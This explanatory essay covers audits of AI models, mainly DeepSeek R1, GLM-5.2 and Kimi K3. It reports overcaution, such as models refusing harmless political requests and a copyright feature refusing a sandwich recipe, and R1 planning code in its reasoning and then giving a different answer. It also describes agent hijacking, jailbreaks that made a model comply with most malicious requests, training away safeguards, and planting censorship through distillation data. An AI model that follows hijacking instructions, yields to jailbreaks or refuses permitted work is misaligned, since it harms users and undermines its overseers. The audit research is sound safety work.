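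Auditors can do all this without the developer's knowledge. A company that serves a model sees every question, so it could block sensitive ones or correct an embarrassing answer before anyone else checks it. This is one reason it matters that CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers. The agency warns that tests through the developers' APIs may give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

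### Is the censorship in the model or the service?

In February and March 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara used DeepSeek's API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics, one per prompt (*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, 2025). The topics came from China Digital Times, a news organisation that archives articles censored in China.

The API rejected four prompts with the error message "Content Exists Risk" and returned a blank reply to eight. For another 72 topics, R1's reasoning trace discussed the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Nothing like this happened with 20 comparison topics, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

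The error message must have come from DeepSeek's service, since a language model only produces text. The 72 evasive answers could come from the weights or from a filter that acts after the trace, and a test through the API can't distinguish the two. Counting keywords is also a crude measure, because an answer that discussed the topic in other words would count as evasive.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that R1 still censors its answers when someone runs it privately. It usually skips the reasoning and gives a stock answer praising China or its government. Less often, it skips the reasoning and refuses. The team drew up 96 sensitive categories and had GPT-4.1 write 30 questions for each. R1 censored all 30 answers in 66 of the categories. The lowest censorship rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign that led to a famine around 1960.

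These rates are far higher than the 13% of topics that Qiu and colleagues found blocked, blank or evasive, although both teams took their topics from the same archive. Language doesn't explain the difference, because Naseh and colleagues found that R1 also censored 99.6% of their English prompts after translation into Chinese. But the teams asked different questions and defined censorship differently. Naseh's team counted an answer as censored only if R1 skipped its reasoning, while in Qiu's study R1 wrote a reasoning trace on every topic that got a reply. A censorship rate for R1 therefore means little without the questions and the definition behind it.

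The security company CrowdStrike found a third pattern when it ran R1's full weights directly, to rule out any filter in DeepSeek's app or API. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the reasoning trace often contained a detailed plan for the code before a one-line refusal.

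| Behaviour | How the auditors ran R1 | Source of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Error message on 4 of 646 topics | DeepSeek's API | Service |
| Blank reply on 8 topics | DeepSeek's API | Unclear |
| Trace discusses the topic but the answer avoids it, on 72 topics | DeepSeek's API | Unclear, perhaps the weights |
| Stock answer or refusal with no reasoning | Private copy | Weights |
| Plan for the code, then a refusal | Private copy | Weights |

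CrowdStrike's result makes it more likely that the 72 evasive answers also came from the weights, since R1 can evidently plan one answer and give another even when no filter is running.

Nobody outside the company can draw up such a table for a proprietary model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses R1 to make this point, and says that outsiders can't distinguish a closed model's own behaviour from external filtering.

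Proprietary and American models have political leanings too. *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) found that commercial models described China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus both did this. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1, like R1, refused political requests that had almost no harmful intent.

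In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The difference shrank on less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering questions in general.

### Removing the censorship

Because R1's weights are public, other people could retrain it. The search company Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them and trained a version called R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues tested R1-1776 on 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and found that, by their criteria, it censored none of them.

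In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built a program that searches for topics a model refuses to discuss and uses each one it finds to look for related ones. It tests each candidate with six requests and counts the topic as forbidden if the model refuses at least half. A 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776 passed this test at its original precision, but when the team stored its weights at 8 bits, refusals in line with Communist Party positions came back. Many people run the smaller 8-bit version, and testing only the original would have missed these refusals.

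The program also misses some refused topics. Rager and colleagues tested it on Tulu 3, whose developers published its safety training data, so the team knew 36 topics that the model should refuse. The program found about five-sixths of them. Auditors can't calculate a similar success rate for R1 because DeepSeek has not released its training data.

### Code for politically sensitive customers

CrowdStrike also tested whether politics affects the code R1 writes. It took 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as that the code was for a financial institution in Taiwan. Each model attempted every task five times with each of 121 combinations of details, giving 30,250 answers per model.

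A language model judged whether the code was secure. When a person checked 85 answers, the judge had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

When the prompt included no added details, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports 16% for one of the Western open models in the same test, so R1's rate was not unusually high. It rose to 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

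That increase of eight points comes from only one of the 121 combinations. Each combination has 250 answers, which gives the difference a standard error of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{250} + \frac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250}} \approx 3.8 \text{ points}$$

The increase is therefore about 2.2 standard errors, and with so many combinations, one or two might be that large by chance. The broader pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike found significant increases for mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs as well as Tibet. The judge's 9% error rate probably doesn't explain the pattern, unless the judge was harsher on code that mentioned these subjects.

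CrowdStrike suggests that R1 learned to associate these groups with something bad while learning to follow Chinese content rules, and that this affected unrelated work. It doesn't think DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. CrowdStrike sells security products and so benefits from concern about AI-written code, but anyone with enough hardware can repeat its test on the same weights.

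### Comparing the insides of two models

The audits so far all began with a suspicion about politics. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) instead tried to find differences between two models without deciding in advance what to look for.

Their method describes each model's activations as a mixture of features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. A program learns a dictionary of features with three parts: features that only model A can use ($E_A$), features that only model B can use ($E_B$) and features that both share ($S$). It tries to reconstruct each model's activations $x$ as closely as possible from the features that model may use. The main part of the error that it minimises is

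$$\lVert x_A - \hat{x}_A(E_A, S)\rVert^2 + \lVert x_B - \hat{x}_B(E_B, S)\rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. An ordinary dictionary tends to treat everything as shared, so it can miss a concept that matters in only one model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the dictionary on 100 million pairs of activations from two models processing the same text. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and a small DeepSeek model with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They checked what a feature did by strengthening or weakening it while the model generated text.

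- **Communist Party alignment**, in Qwen and the DeepSeek model. Weakening this feature made Qwen willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and strengthening it produced strongly pro-government statements.
- **American exceptionalism**, in Llama. Strengthening it made the model assert American superiority. Weakening it had no noticeable effect.
- **Copyright refusal**, in gpt-oss. Without it, the model tried to write out the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody", though not accurately. With too much of it, the model refused to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because it treated the recipe as copyrighted.

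Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that the Communist Party feature turned up in all five runs of the method and the American one in four. These experiments show that the features affect what the models write, which testing outputs alone couldn't show. They don't show whether a developer added a feature deliberately or the model learned it from ordinary training text.

The method also flags thousands of features, most of which don't matter. In a test on artificial data with known differences, it found more of the real differences than older methods did but usually raised more false alarms. Anthropic had not yet tried it on the most advanced models when it published the results.

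Bricken works at Anthropic, and Jiralerspong did the research as a fellow there. All four models in the study have open weights, but outsiders can't run the same comparison on Claude.

### Security and safeguards

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4.

One test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker gives an AI agent malicious instructions to divert it from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

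R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, when CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

When CAISI announced these results, it quoted the US commerce secretary as saying they showed that "American AI dominates". The presentation is clearly political, but it can't explain a gap as large as 94% against 8%. The gap could be smaller with another jailbreak, since developers can train a model to resist a well-known one. The results given as multiples are harder to interpret, because "12 times as likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

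Open-weight models can resist many hijacking attacks. In CAISI's July 2026 tests, none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI had a program search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the proprietary American ones. It also refused most openly malicious hacking requests. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

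*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) shows how hard it can be to separate a model's safeguards from its provider's. Agarwal tested the model through Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter active, and through another host without a filter. K3's reasoning was on in the first set-up and off in the second, so any difference in behaviour could come from the filter, the reasoning or the host. A test that changed only the filter would isolate its effect.

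### How much memory a model needs

Anyone who wants to run a model privately first needs enough memory for the weights. The amount in gigabytes is

$$\text{memory} = \text{parameters in billions} \times \frac{\text{bits per weight}}{8}$$

| Model | Parameters (billions) | 16 bits (GB) | 8 bits (GB) | 4 bits (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | 14 | 7 | 3.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 | 64 | 32 | 16 |
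| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70 | 140 | 70 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 1,342 | 671 | 336 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 5,600 | 2,800 | 1,400 |

A high-end graphics card for a home computer has 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory. The 32-billion-parameter model fits on one at 4 bits, but R1 would need more than ten. R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, which makes it faster but doesn't save much memory, because the next token may use different ones.

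These figures cover only the weights. The computer also has to store intermediate results for the whole conversation, which take up more memory as the conversation gets longer. According to Wu and colleagues, the official guide for Kimi K2, an older Moonshot model, lists 16 data-centre chips as the minimum for running its 8-bit weights with a context of 128,000 tokens. Most people who use models of this size therefore pay a host, so they can't inspect the activations or keep their questions private.

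### Small models with famous names

Most people who run "R1" at home use one of DeepSeek's six distilled versions, which have 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. These are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on 800,000 examples, so their architecture and original training data differ from R1's.

An audit of R1 doesn't necessarily apply to the six models. When Naseh and colleagues gave them the 10,030 prompts that R1 censors, the models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the prompts. Even V3, which shares R1's base model, censored only about 13%.

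But Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version refuses a range of topics sensitive to the Communist Party, often skipping its reasoning just as R1 does. The same model censored only 0.15% of the prompts in the other study. One likely reason for the difference is that Rager's program searches for refusals, so it can find forbidden topics that hardly affect an average over thousands of prompts. CrowdStrike also tested this version and found that its code often showed even stronger political bias than R1's.

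Naseh and colleagues tested how easily distillation could pass on censorship. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the combined set. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. The 30 answers were about 3% of the training set, and the same share of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would be about 23,000. The distilled models' low censorship rates suggest that DeepSeek's set contained far fewer censored answers than that.

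A distilled model can also inherit behaviour from the model it was built on. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the Communist Party feature in a small DeepSeek model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-8B has a similar feature, so the DeepSeek model may have inherited it from Qwen3-8B rather than from R1.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models of the day within a year. Its list of work on open-weight models, which runs to late October 2026, has no newer estimate. If the estimate still held in December 2026, a home computer could run models that match the best of late 2025. These would mostly be new small models, not shrunken copies of the old large ones. Small models can be trained for well-known benchmarks, so they may be further behind in everyday work.

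### Patient data

Hospitals have a reason to run a model themselves, since patient records then never have to leave the building. A proprietary provider can promise not to keep the data, but the hospital has to trust that promise.

R1 seems accurate enough to make this worth considering. *DeepSeek in Healthcare* (Ye, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a survey of medical research, describes a comparison on ophthalmology questions in which R1 and OpenAI's o1 both scored 82%, with R1 costing far less to run. It also reports that R1 was about as good as o1 at supporting diagnosis in children.

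The survey is not always careful. It calls Mixtral, an open-weight model, closed-source, and it gives R1's AIME score as 86.7%, although DeepSeek reports 79.8% for single answers. The ophthalmology result is for written questions, and a model that answers them well may still do badly with incomplete records and real patients.

Running R1 locally for privacy would bring a hospital other expenses and more work. A single hospital may not benefit from the lower running cost, because it would have to buy enough hardware for 671 billion parameters and might leave it idle at night. A distilled version would be much cheaper, but there is no reason to assume it would also score 82%. The hospital would have to install its own filters, monitor the answers and decide when to upgrade. Ye and colleagues warn that R1 is vulnerable to manipulation and bias, and the hospital would have no provider monitoring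 for either.

Running the model locally also lets the hospital test one version on its own past cases and keep using exactly that version, whereas a service might change without notice.

### Releases that nobody can undo

The stability that helps a hospital also means a developer can't fix a dangerous open-weight model after releasing it. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it and for what. Anthropic changed its hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 for every customer soon after researchers complained. If auditors find a serious flaw in an open-weight model, the developer can publish a better version, but people can keep using the old one.

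Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Someone could train away its refusal to help with weapons, just as Perplexity can train away censorship. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with prompts, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A proprietary model's safeguards can fail too, but an attacker can't edit its weights without stealing them.

Weights can't be withdrawn once they are released, which is a strong argument for testing models beforehand. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI assessed the model's hacking ability between those dates. Eleven days is a short time for testing, and audits that need the weights usually can't start until after release.

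Developers of proprietary models can give evaluators extra time and a level of access that the public never gets. CAISI, for example, got versions of American models with the outer safeguards switched off, though it reached them through cloud services and did not run the weights itself. The companies decide who gets this access, so a critic they turn away can't check the results. By contrast, anyone who doubts CrowdStrike's or Naseh's findings about R1 can download the same weights and try to disprove those findings.
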